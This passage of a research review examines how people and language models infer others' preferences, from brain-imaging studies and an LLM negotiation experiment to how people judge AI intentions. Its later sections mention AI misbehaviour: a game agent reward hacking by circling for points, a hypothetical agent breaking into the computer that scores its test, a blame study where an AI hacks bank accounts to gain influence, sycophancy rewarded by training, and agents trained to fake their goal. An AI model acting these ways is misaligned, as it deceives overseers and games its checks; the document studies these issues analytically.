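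The analysis they describe is weaker than that. They used a regression to predict the strangers' real preferences from each participant's guesses, her own preferences and her beliefs about most people. They found that participants whose guesses had a larger coefficient were also more accurate. The correlation was significant for films (0.51) and marginally significant for foods (0.40). But the coefficient and accuracy both measure how well someone's guesses match the strangers' answers, so they would tend to be correlated anyway. A more direct test would be whether the average coefficient was above zero.

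A coin toss may also be too easy a standard. If the strangers liked three quarters of the items, a participant who answered "like" three quarters of the time at random would be right

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$$

of the time. The real share was probably lower, given how the researchers chose the items, but even a moderate imbalance would raise the score that people could reach by guessing.

Some strangers were easier to read than others, but those whose taste in films was easy to guess were no easier to read about food (a correlation of −0.02). If some faces were more revealing in general, the same strangers should have been easy to read about both. Perhaps the strangers whose taste in films was easy to guess were those who liked popular films, but nine faces are too few to tell.

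The researchers could check this by scoring each participant's guesses about one stranger against another stranger's answers. If guesses about Marta matched her tastes 62% of the time and other women's tastes 60% of the time, only two percentage points would come from reading Marta herself. Those two points would be the differential accuracy that Cronbach wanted to isolate.

Kang and colleagues found that more accurate participants had more activity in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex when judging strangers than when judging for themselves. Participants whose own preferences had more influence on their guesses had more activity in a ventral region. Both results compare one person with another, and they may not mean that reading others and projecting onto them rely on separate regions. The study found no region whose activity differed between a participant's correct and incorrect guesses,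 so the dorsal activity may reflect something that careful people do on every trial, such as concentrating.

The ventral result also may not be the same as the one for political allies. Its peak is about 34 millimetres from the ventral peak that Mitchell and colleagues reported, compared with about 44 millimetres between their ventral and dorsal peaks. Peak locations vary a good deal in small studies, but the shared label "ventral medial prefrontal" is little evidence that the two studies detected the same process.

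### A second look at the face task

In *Neural representations in mPFC and insula encode individual differences*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, repeated the task with 38 women, who guessed the answers of eight strangers of both sexes. The scoring was stricter, and a guess counted as correct only if it matched the stranger's exact answer on a four-point scale. Participants were correct 31% of the time, compared with the 25% the researchers expected by chance. This baseline is again lenient, because if the strangers gave one of the four answers 35% of the time, someone who always guessed that answer would beat the average participant.

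More accurate participants again had more dorsal activity, but this time they also had more ventral activity. The researchers hadn't expected this, because the earlier study had linked ventral activity to projection. They suggest that accurate people have come to want to predict others well and that ventral activity reflects this motivation, but they didn't test this. The difference between the studies could also have arisen because participants' own tastes were a better guide to the second set of strangers. Those who projected more would then have been more accurate, as can happen in similar couples.

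The 2025 study then compared patterns of activity instead of average levels. For each of the 703 possible pairs of participants, the researchers calculated how much the two differed in accuracy and how much their patterns differed in each of 183 brain regions. Participants with similar accuracy had similar patterns in the insula and the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, two regions involved in sensing the state of one's own body. The researchers say that the role of these regions in the task remains unclear, so the result does not establish that people read others by consulting their own feelings.

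When Kang and colleagues counted only whether participants had correctly judged "like" or "dislike", activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and insula was no longer related to accuracy. They suggest that exact judgements require more thought about the other person. But the 2013 study scored its participants on "like or dislike", so the second study didn't reproduce the original link using the same measure.

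### Keeping track of another person's choices

People in the snack study could update their beliefs about a partner after every answer. In *The neural basis of shared preference learning*, Farmer, Hertz and Hamilton (2019) looked for signs of such updating in the brains of 25 people. On each of 80 trials, participants chose one of two paintings and then saw the choices of two supposed earlier participants. A computer generated both choices so that one partner agreed with the participant 75% of the time and the other 25%.

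Farmer and colleagues compared two ways of keeping track, both based on prediction errors, the differences between what people expect and what happens. If $A$ is the current expectation and $c$ is the latest outcome, scored 1 or −1, the error and the new expectation are

$$e = c - A, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + 0.5\,e$$

In the similarity version, $c$ is 1 whenever a partner agrees with the participant. In the consistency version, it is 1 whenever a partner does what that partner usually does. The two versions are identical for the partner who usually agrees, but every number changes sign for the one who usually disagrees. Suppose this second partner disagrees three times in a row and then agrees. In the similarity version, the expectation starts at 0 and falls to −0.875 after the three disagreements, so the agreement produces an error of 1.875. In the consistency version, the error is −1.875.

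The comparison therefore depends on how the brain responds when a dissimilar partner unexpectedly agrees with the participant. It could respond as it does when a similar partner agrees, or as it does when a similar partner acts out of character. Most results favoured the second possibility. Several regions that other studies have linked to mentalizing, including the precuneus, were more active when either partner acted out of character, and activity in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex rose as a partner became more predictable. Only visual areas fit the first possibility, responding more when either partner unexpectedly disagreed with the participant.

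This suggests that people keep a separate record for each person, which they must do to get beyond projection. But both partners also acted out of character less often than in character, and some of these regions might respond to any rare event. A control task with no partner, like the one Tarantola and colleagues used, would help rule this out. Farmer and colleagues also didn't ask participants to predict the choices, so they had to assume how fast participants learned and couldn't relate brain activity to accuracy.

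Participants didn't need to understand anyone's taste in art to predict the partners' choices, because the computer based both partners' choices on the participant's own. Someone who predicted her own choice for the first partner and the opposite for the second would have been right 75% of the time for both. She would have used her own choices to predict those of a dissimilar person without projecting, but she wouldn't have learned what either partner saw in a painting.

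Participants rated the similar partner as more trustworthy, much as people are less suspicious of similar partners in games about money. However, the gap didn't change significantly from the first ratings, which participants gave before seeing any of the partners' choices. The faces that Farmer and colleagues assigned to the partners may have contributed to the gap.

Researchers can't yet use imaging to tell understanding from projection, because observers consult their own preferences in both. More activity in a region linked to the self is compatible with either, and also with those preferences interfering with judgement. Researchers would learn more by relating that activity to particular mistakes about real targets, such as the strangers in the face task, whose preferences sometimes match the observer's and sometimes don't. More ventral activity should go with better guesses where observer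 and target agree. It should also go with worse guesses where they differ, but only if it reflects projection. Most of the evidence in such a test would come from the mistakes, which researchers can record without a scanner. The scanner could add a measure of how much people consult their own preferences, independent of their answers, but researchers would first have to show that ventral activity reflects this rather than liking or value.

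## Tests on language models as observers

Ideally, a researcher would test how an observer's preferences affect a judgement by showing one person the same evidence twice and changing only what that person wants. This doesn't work because people remember the first reading. Researchers can assign preferences to different people at random, as in the token experiment suggested earlier, but those people will also differ in other ways. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the researcher puts it in the input. The researcher can therefore run it twice on identical evidence and change only the numbers that describe its preferences.

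### One transcript, two payoff tables

For *Mind or Message?*, a preprint from September 2026, Li and colleagues invented 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supply contract with five issues to settle. The two sides always had different top priorities but wanted the same outcome on one issue. Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times. They swapped roles and were either required to describe their priorities honestly or allowed to misrepresent them.

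The resulting 160 negotiations read well, and 96.2% ended in a deal. But 76.6% of the deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Picking at random from the packages both sides would accept would have missed it 75.2% of the time.

Li and colleagues then had a single model, the reader, answer questions about the saved transcripts. To test for projection, they told the reader that it was an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind, and gave it a payoff table that either matched the target's or was opposed to it. The transcript was identical in both versions.

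The reader named the target's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposed one. Guessing would give 20%. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 19.1. That interval is probably a little too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 160 negotiations were independent, but each set of four shared the same tables. Still, the gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of model family and role, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

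### Why inference alone predicts no gap

Let $D$ be the transcript, $t$ the target's payoff table and $s$ the reader's. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(t \mid D, s) \propto P(D \mid t, s)\, P(t \mid s)$$

The negotiators wrote the transcript before the reader received its table, so $s$ can't have affected $D$, and the first term is $P(D \mid t)$. If the reader's table also gives no information about the target's, the second term is $P(t)$. Neither term then depends on the reader's table, so the answer should be the same in both versions.

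Li and colleagues conclude that the gap is projection rather than inference. However, a reader might reasonably expect people with a stake in the same kind of deal to want similar things. Its prior would then be based on what it wants itself, so $s$ would stay in the second term, and the reader's table could reasonably decide the answer when the transcript was ambiguous.

Li and colleagues likewise suggest that the reader falls back on its own preferences when the evidence doesn't settle the question. They didn't test this, because the reader always saw the whole transcript. Since the negotiations averaged about six turns, a follow-up could show the reader two turns, then four, then all of them. If the reader's preferences act as a prior, the gap should shrink as it sees more turns.

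The gap may also have little to do with the reader's own preferences. The payoff table is part of the model's input, and the model may be more likely to name an issue with a large number next to it. Tarantola and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the snack study by repeating the task without a partner. Li and colleagues could present the same table as the preferences of an unrelated person, such as last year's job applicant. If the gap stayed the same, it would be wrong to call it self-projection. None of the nine versions of the task they ran includes this control.

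The models' wrong answers could also help show whether they are projecting. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a test of 103 models that process both images and text, separates wrong answers that repeat the model's own view from other wrong answers. With five issues and a table opposed to the other party's, a reader that erred at random would name its own top priority in a quarter of its wrong answers. A much higher share would show that its table was biasing its answers toward its own priorities. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not this breakdown.

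There is little sign that the matching table gave the reader any self-insight. The table improved the reader's ranking of the target's priorities, but the reader could have copied that ranking from it. The reader's estimate of the worst deal the target would accept was off by 22.2 points out of 100 with the matching table and 22.3 with the opposed one. A reader that used its own preferences to understand why the target made each concession should have estimated that limit more accurately with the matching table.

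### A gain from similarity or a loss from difference

In another version, the reader was again an outsider but had neither the matching nor the opposed table, and it was right 53.8% of the time. If this reader is a neutral baseline, similarity raised accuracy by 12.8 points and difference lowered it by only 2.2, so most of the gap came from similarity.

But the reader had a payoff table in this version too, and Li and colleagues don't say whose. They describe the version as a control for the outsider framing, so the reader probably kept the table of the negotiator facing the target. That negotiator's top priority always differed from the target's. If the reader did keep that table, 53.8% is the score of another dissimilar observer and doesn't show how well a neutral one would do.

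The gap gives a rough idea of how much similarity helps and difference hurts. Suppose the reader's table determines the answer for 15 transcripts in every 100, so that the reader gets those right with a matching table and wrong with an opposed one. If those transcripts contained no clues, a neutral reader guessing among the five issues would get three of them right and score 54.6% overall. Similarity would then add 12 points and difference would subtract 3. If the neutral reader could read those transcripts as well as the other 85, it would get about nine right and score 60.7%. Similarity would then add about 6 points and difference would subtract about 9.

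The published figures don't show whether the gap is mostly a gain or mostly a loss. Testing a reader whose table gave 20 points to every issue would help settle this.

### Tone, status and confidence

Li and colleagues also rewrote the target's messages in a more assertive or a more accommodating tone without changing the offers. The reader was right 52.5% of the time with the assertive version and 47.2% with the accommodating one. Its accuracy was 52.8% whether they described the target as senior or junior. Li and colleagues infer that the reader's own stake, not general suggestibility, influences its judgments.

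This comparison probably makes tone and status look less influential than they are. A matching table pushes the reader towards the right answer and an opposed one pushes it away, so nearly every answer that the table changes adds to the gap. A status label pushes in neither direction, so it could turn a tenth of the answers from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right without changing accuracy. Counting the changed answers would be fairer. The label did affect another judgement, as the reader predicted that a "senior" target would hold out for a deal worth 1.1 points more, although the label gave no information about that.

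On average, the reader stated barely more confidence in its right answers (0.537 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in its wrong ones (0.520). Across the eight versions that asked about the target's priorities, its confidence averaged about 0.53 and it was right about 54% of the time. If the ratings are probabilities, they roughly matched the reader's overall accuracy but were nearly useless for telling which answers to doubt.

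Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, offers a theoretical reason why observers may not notice such errors. Two people can use the same word for different private concepts. If Ines uses "free time" to mean evenings and Marta uses it to mean long holidays, Ines can fit what Marta says into her own concept and notice nothing wrong until Marta does something unexpected. The paper presents no experiment to support this. But the idea fits the negotiation test, because someone reading a fixed transcript can't see what the target does next and correct the mistake.

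### One model on both sides

In the last version, the model took one negotiator's perspective and predicted what the other negotiator thought the first one's top priority was. Its prediction matched the other negotiator's reported belief 72.5% of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models follow the conversation better than the thinking behind it.

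But the same model gave both answers. It first reported the other side's belief after reading the transcript, then predicted that report from the same transcript with a different table. It could have reached much of the 72.5% by working out which priority the transcript suggested and giving that answer both times. That would be projection, which works well when the observer and the target are the same model.

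The main result is also limited because it comes from only one reader, and another model might project more, less or not at all. Li and colleagues don't name any of their models, so the reader's strength is hard to judge. The scenarios are synthetic and all have the same structure. The effect needs replication with other models and less regular negotiations before anyone treats it as a general property of language models.

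Inferring how people read each other from these tests would be a bigger mistake. A model that receives a table of points hasn't lived with those preferences for years, as a person might have, and it may use the table in ways that have no counterpart in people. Stanley and colleagues found no clear sign of projection among people playing games involving points, although their study could have missed a moderate effect.

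### False consensus with assigned choices

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, used the four stories that Ross, Greene and House had used to show the false consensus effect in people. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral each play 40 college students. When the models were free to choose, their answers were too uniform to compare. GPT-4, for example, chose to write a term paper alone in all 40 roles. Choi and colleagues therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree.

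The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen it. The figures for people come from the 1977 study.

| Story | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
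| Space programme | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The models' gaps were smaller than people's in 12 of the 16 cases. Only Mixtral's gap in the supermarket story exceeded 33 points, the most that Dawes's argument justifies for someone whose only evidence about what people would choose is their own choice. The same model could show a large effect in one story and almost none in another, so its average is a poor guide to how it would behave in a new situation.

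Asking for more reasoning helped only sometimes. GPT-4's gap in the space story fell from 20.0 points to 0.3 when it reasoned before answering, but its gap in the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5 when it reasoned and then reconsidered.

### Whether stronger models project less

These four models are now old, and tests of newer ones have mostly examined the projection of knowledge or ability. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave models a story about Alice, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. The question is where Alice will look first. In an earlier study, people who knew where the violin had gone rated Alice as 11 percentage points more likely to look there first than people who didn't know.

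GPT-5 correctly gave the blue container a probability of about 100%, whether or not it was told the violin's new location. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gave it only 12% to 35% and often answered where the violin might be instead of where Alice would expect it. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, it predicted that they would give the blue container 80% to 85%, but they had given it 59% to 71%. GPT-5 may have overestimated how similar people's reasoning is to its own. But its reasoning often cited research on simpler versions with two containers, so it may instead have applied knowledge about people in general to the wrong task.

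Stronger models have less of an advantage at judging what students find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), by Ming Li, Han Chen and colleagues, more than 20 models estimated the difficulty of exam questions. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Advanced models tended to overestimate the students, as one would expect if they were projecting their own ability. But they weren't simply reporting their own difficulties, because the models' own mistakes matched what students found hard even less well than their estimates did. The models were also close to chance at predicting their own mistakes.

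If models know themselves poorly, their accuracy is unlikely to come from self-insight. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When asked directly, models were right 95.0% of the time about what a teammate knew, but only 61.5% of the time about what they knew themselves.

None of this shows whether stronger models project their *preferences* less. A model can keep its own knowledge out of a prediction about Alice's violin and still use its own payoff table to guess a negotiator's priorities when they are unclear. Running the frozen-transcript test on several generations of models would test this more directly.

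### Tests whose characters resemble the model

A model's score on a test of understanding others can depend on whom the test asks about. Suppose the reader in the negotiation study took a test in which 90% of the targets shared its preferences and the rest had opposed ones. At the accuracy rates Li and colleagues found, it would score about 65%. If only 10% shared its preferences, it would score about 53%. A developer who compared the two scores might mistake the change in targets for an improvement in the model.

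Most tests don't give the model a payoff table, but its answers can still favour some preferences over others, as when GPT-4 made the same choice about the term paper 40 times. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models overestimate how common the main opinion is within a group, and that larger models don't seem to do better. A model that gives the popular answer would therefore do well on a test full of characters with ordinary wishes, whether it relies on projection or on knowledge of the population.

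Test designers could first ask the model several times, in different words, what it would choose in each character's place. They could then report separate scores for characters who are similar to the model and those who are not, as Li and colleagues recommend. They could also include enough characters with unusual wishes to make the score for dissimilar characters reliable.

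## People judging the intentions of AI systems

People also judge the intentions of AI systems. An AI system's preferences come from its training and instructions, and may differ from an observer's own more than those of anyone she has met. Most of the evidence on how people judge each other concerns modest differences, such as preferring one snack to another. The explanations for that evidence make quite different predictions about how people will judge a system with preferences this unfamiliar.

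### A target far from every judge

Suppose Ines and Tom supervise an AI agent that pays invoices. They want to know how much weight it gives to staying within its permissions when breaking them would finish the job sooner. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ines gives this a weight of 8 in her own work and Tom gives it 4. The agent's choices correspond to a weight of 2. As in the earlier example, each of the agent's actions gives them a reading of its weight with a variance of 4, and both expect other people's weights to differ from their own by about 1 point ($\tau^2 = 1$).

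The table shows their average judgements. Under interference, the weight on their own preference stays at 0.5. In the last row, they don't start from their own preference, but each reading has a variance of 16 because they have never acted on preferences like the agent's, so they find its actions harder to interpret.

| Explanation | After 4 readings (Ines / Tom) | After 64 readings (Ines / Tom) |
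|---|---|---|
| Pure projection | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Interference | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 |
| Self-based prior | 5 / 3 | 2.4 / 2.1 |
| Self-insight that no longer helps | 2 / 2, each typically off by 2 | 2 / 2, each typically off by 0.5 |

In the first three rows, the errors lean towards the judge's own values. Averaging the two opinions doesn't remove these errors, because Ines and Tom are both above the agent. The errors in the last row have no set direction, so averaging over more judges or more actions helps.

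A judge who starts from herself will also be too confident. After four readings, Ines, using a self-based prior, thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent is between 3.6 and 6.4. After 16 readings, her range is 2.3 to 4.1, which still excludes the right answer. She calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that an AI agent will be about as close to her as a colleague would be.

Her expected squared error after four readings is 9.25, compared with 1 if she ignored her own preference, because 6 points is far beyond the distance at which starting from her own preference helps. She could correct this by assuming a greater distance. If she assumed that AI agents are typically 6 points away from her ($\tau^2 = 36$), her own preference would have a weight of only 0.03, and her expected squared error would be 0.97.

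### Knowledge of people as a starting point

Whether people make that allowance depends on their starting point for judging something that isn't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that people are more likely to attribute human characteristics to a non-human when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. They proposed that people are also more likely to do this when they want to understand and predict the non-human, or when they want company.

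According to *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on how children engage with voice assistants, this knowledge has two parts that are hard to separate. Egocentric knowledge is what a person knows from her own experience, and homocentric knowledge is what she knows about humans in general.

Starting from oneself and starting from a typical person lead to different mistakes. If Ines and Tom each start from themselves, they disagree, which warns them of a possible mistake. If both start from what they think a typical person would do, say a weight of 6, both will average 4 after four readings, so they will agree and both be wrong. Population knowledge helps predict a stranger's choice of snack because the stranger belongs to the population, but an AI agent may not belong to it in any relevant sense.

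Designers can make knowledge of people come to mind more easily. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people may draw on self-knowledge to judge a robot if it has a human-like body, voice or gestures, or if they feel it belongs to their own group. Language models have no body, but they produce fluent language, which until recently only people could do.

Text that is coherent, refers to its author or expresses emotion gives readers the impression of a mind like their own, even when it isn't good evidence of one. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Knowing that a program wrote the text may not be enough to dispel it. Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't make every psychological description of an AI system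 mistaken.

Human-sounding language can raise assumed similarity without raising actual similarity. Suppose Ines had allowed for a distance of 6 points, but the agent's friendly messages lead her to treat it like a colleague again. Her expected squared error rises from 0.97 to 9.25, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

Fluent language could be some evidence that a model is similar to people, because a model that learned from human writing may have picked up human preferences along with the vocabulary. But a developer can instruct the same model to argue either side of a question, and it will be equally fluent on both.

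### Too much intention and too little

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 results from 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. People attributed less capacity for intentional action to the artificial partners, a medium-to-large difference, and held them less responsible for outcomes. Yet they trusted both kinds of partner about equally. The evidence for this was strong when researchers measured behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous when they asked people how much they trusted the partner.

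So people may rely on a machine without thinking that it intends anything. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and people secretly controlled some of the "machines", so the averages may not hold for current systems. The studies also can't show whether people attributed too little intention or the right amount.

Individual experiments suggest that people can err in both directions. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a human or a robot offered people either a cookie or a cookie plus $2. In an earlier study with human givers, adding the money lowered the share who accepted from 39.4% to 20.5% in person and from 55.2% to 34.6% online. The explanation was that people expect others to be self-interested, so when someone is generous for no apparent reason, they imagine a hidden drawback, such as a poisoned cookie.

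Lebrun and colleagues found that the money also made people less likely to accept the robot's offer, though people accepted offers from the robot more often overall. A robot has no use for a cookie or $2, so giving them away shouldn't look like a sacrifice. If participants still found the offer suspicious, they had apparently applied an expectation about human selfishness to a robot. Some may instead have suspected the robot's programmer, which would be an ordinary and reasonable judgement about a person.

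In another experiment, people saw less intention in a remark when they thought it came from an AI system. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, someone says that they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Some participants believed that the replies came from another person and others that they came from an AI companion, but the researchers had written all of them in advance.

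Participants judged whether each reply fitted the statement before it. If it didn't, they classified it as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. They chose irony significantly less often when they thought an AI companion had replied. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed weaker responses to the AI's ironic replies, early on and at the later stage when readers work out a non-literal meaning.

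The words were identical, so the difference came from what participants believed about the speaker. This difference may reflect a stereotype of machines as literal-minded, since people rely more on stereotypes when judging others who seem unlike them. It is impossible to tell whether the stereotype made participants less accurate, because no AI system had written the replies or intended anything by them.

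Human-like cues may lead people to attribute their own motives to an AI system, while the label "AI" may lead them to dismiss a deliberate act as a malfunction. Someone who expects only projection could therefore miss the second mistake. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine could reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

### Blame when the facts are known

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants what an AI system had done, so they didn't have to infer it. In the first study, a user asks a system to make money, and the system chooses to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the system an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

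A second study, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what:

| Who chose the goal and the means | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, system chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| System chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants took account of who had decided to hack the accounts but seem to have cared much less about why. In the last version, the system wanted money to gain influence over society, but participants blamed it no more on average than when it was carrying out a user's harmless request. Perhaps the hacking was bad enough in either case, or perhaps participants didn't take the system's desire for power seriously.

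Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. People consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI system, even when the action was the same. This fits the finding that people see less capacity for intentional action in machines. Blame ratings are therefore a poor measure of how well someone has read a system's intention, since two people can agree on what the system was trying to do and still blame it to different degrees.

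### Trusting a system that agrees with you

People can also easily mistake trust for understanding. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) asked 1,000 people for their views on a topic, such as the value of space exploration, then had them discuss it with GPT-5 for a few minutes. They had instructed the model to argue for or against, at random, and to be extroverted or introverted.

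People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent. So similarity of opinion seems to matter, but similarity in general doesn't explain the result.

Everyone talked to the same model, and its side was assigned at random. Its agreement with a participant was therefore no evidence of whether it was honest or wanted what the participant wanted. Participants may have found arguments for their own side easier to follow, which would explain the higher competence ratings, but an argument being easy to follow is a poor reason to trust the model with anything else.

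Eder and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mehrotra and others, in which people put more trust in artificial agents whose values seemed closer to their own. Such trust can be sensible, but only if the values are actually similar, because the agent is then more likely to choose what its user would have chosen. Eder and colleagues cite research showing that a common training method based on human ratings of a model's answers rewards models for agreeing with users' stated opinions, whether or not those opinions are correct. A user who hears her own views repeated back will overestimate how much she and the model have in common.

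The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in artificial agents, describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. This is reassuring, but people could see how good the advice was, and someone judging a system's intentions may wait a long time for such feedback.

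Even experience with a system may not reveal that its values differ from a person's own. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated a human and a robot that gave different weights to avoiding danger. Trust remained high when the danger was low and fell only when it was high. Trust also stayed low when both were extremely cautious, because the robot seemed overcautious even to a human who shared its values. The level of trust therefore may not show whether values match. The simulated humans followed the researchers' assumptions about how trust changes, so the results show what could happen, not how often it does.

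How close an AI system's preferences are to human ones depends on which people it is compared with. Eder and colleagues cite findings that language models tend to encode values closer to dominant Western perspectives than to those of the varied populations who use them, so the same model may be close to one judge and far from another. A model's measured preferences can also depend on its instructions, as in the experiment that made GPT-5 argue for both sides. A judge who has found a model agreeable in conversation has seen how similar it is to her under only one set of instructions, and should check again if the model will be used for a different task, such as paying invoices.

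### Why behaviour doesn't settle what a system wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a system's preferences, however long someone watches it. They were writing about AI systems that try to infer what people want, but the argument applies to any observer and any target, including a person judging an AI system.

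They divide the target into a reward function $R$, which scores outcomes, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into actions. Let $\pi$ be a complete description of what the target does in every situation. Then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can learn $\pi$ at most, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Any reward function at all will fit, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always produces $\pi$. There is also a planner $-p$ that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. It follows that

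$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

In words, an agent that competently pursues something behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It didn't finish the course, because a bug let it achieve a high score by crashing round in circles. Someone who saw only the boat could explain its behaviour in several ways:

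| What the boat wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| A high score | Competently |
| To finish the race | Badly |
| A low score | So badly that it always does the opposite of what it should |
| Nothing | It follows fixed habits |

A person who would want to win the race is likely to think first that the boat is incompetent, when it is good at something she wouldn't have wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as people normally do, doesn't help much in identifying preferences. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes an explanation barely more complicated, so simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite. They also argue that the explanations people would find reasonable are far from the simplest, because those explanations have to include many specific human biases. This second claim is less secure, since they call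 it a conjecture. The formal results also depend on measuring simplicity in a programming language that counts as reasonable.

Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests that people instinctively model others as being like themselves, which predicts people fairly well because our goals and our ways of predicting each other evolved together. Armstrong thinks people came to believe in gods by modelling the weather and the natural world in the same way.

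This resembles the defence of simulation theory that other people are similar enough to us for our own minds to serve as models of theirs. It also explains why agreement among judges is weak evidence about an AI system. Judges who share the same assumptions will reach the same conclusion even if those assumptions don't fit the system.

AI systems may still be readable. The explanations in the table all describe what the boat has done, but they don't all make the same predictions about a new situation unless one specifies the planner in enough detail. If someone gives the boat an easy route to the finish line, it should cross if it wanted to finish but steered badly, and keep circling if it wanted points. The fully reversed explanation will pass every such test, but it makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so a supervisor who only needs to know what the boat will do can ignore it.

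An observer may not need an exact model of how the target makes decisions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that some small errors in such a model can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Their work is about human targets, so people judging an AI system would first have to establish that their assumptions about how it decides are roughly right.

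Developers also have evidence other than behaviour. In the boat's case, they know that its training rewarded points, which makes the first explanation much more plausible. However, a system in a new situation doesn't necessarily pursue exactly what its training rewarded.

The same difficulty would arise if an AI agent broke into the computer that scores its test. Many human judges would probably guess that the agent wanted the answers, because a person who breaks into an examiner's office usually does. But the agent might instead be trying to find out how the scorer works. Its later behaviour could help distinguish the two aims, since an agent that wanted only the answers would have little reason to study the scorer once it had them.

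### Scoring people against known goals

Researchers can check people's judgements of an agent's goal if the researchers chose that goal themselves. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people short sequences of moves on an 8-by-8 grid and asked which of two goals a player was heading for. Participants earned a 3-cent bonus for each correct answer and would have been right half the time by guessing.

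When the agent took the shortest path to its goal, people were right only about 55% to 60% of the time. They also did no better than about 60% when the agent imitated human players' moves. If people read others well because those others act as they themselves would, the imitator should have been easier to read.

However, the sequences were only four to eight moves long. If a star is in the top left corner and a triangle in the top right, moving straight up doesn't show which one the agent is heading for. People may therefore have scored low because they had too little evidence, rather than because they used it poorly. Comparing them with an ideal observer of the same moves, as Vélez and colleagues did with films, would help to separate these explanations.

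The researchers then trained agents to be readable by rewarding them when a model of a human observer could infer their goal. People did significantly better with these agents. They did best when the model was based on how people actually move, including their mistakes and detours, and less well when it was based on the shortest path. This suggests that people interpreted the agents' moves by comparing them with what a person would do, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would expect. It also shows that a judge's accuracy depends partly on the target. A developer could presumably reverse the method to train an agent to appear to have a different goal.

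People did much better in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), where 100 participants judged which of two goals an agent valued more. Some agents understood the notches in their environment and others didn't. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants were right. In the fourth, where the agent didn't understand the notches and preferred the pink goal, 70% were right.

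People can evidently take account of an agent's different understanding of the world, at least in a simple task. This matters because ignorance can look like a preference. If an agent doesn't know that a route is open, its failure to take it is weak evidence of what it wants. But four scenarios are too few to show how people would manage with an agent whose misunderstandings they had to discover for themselves.

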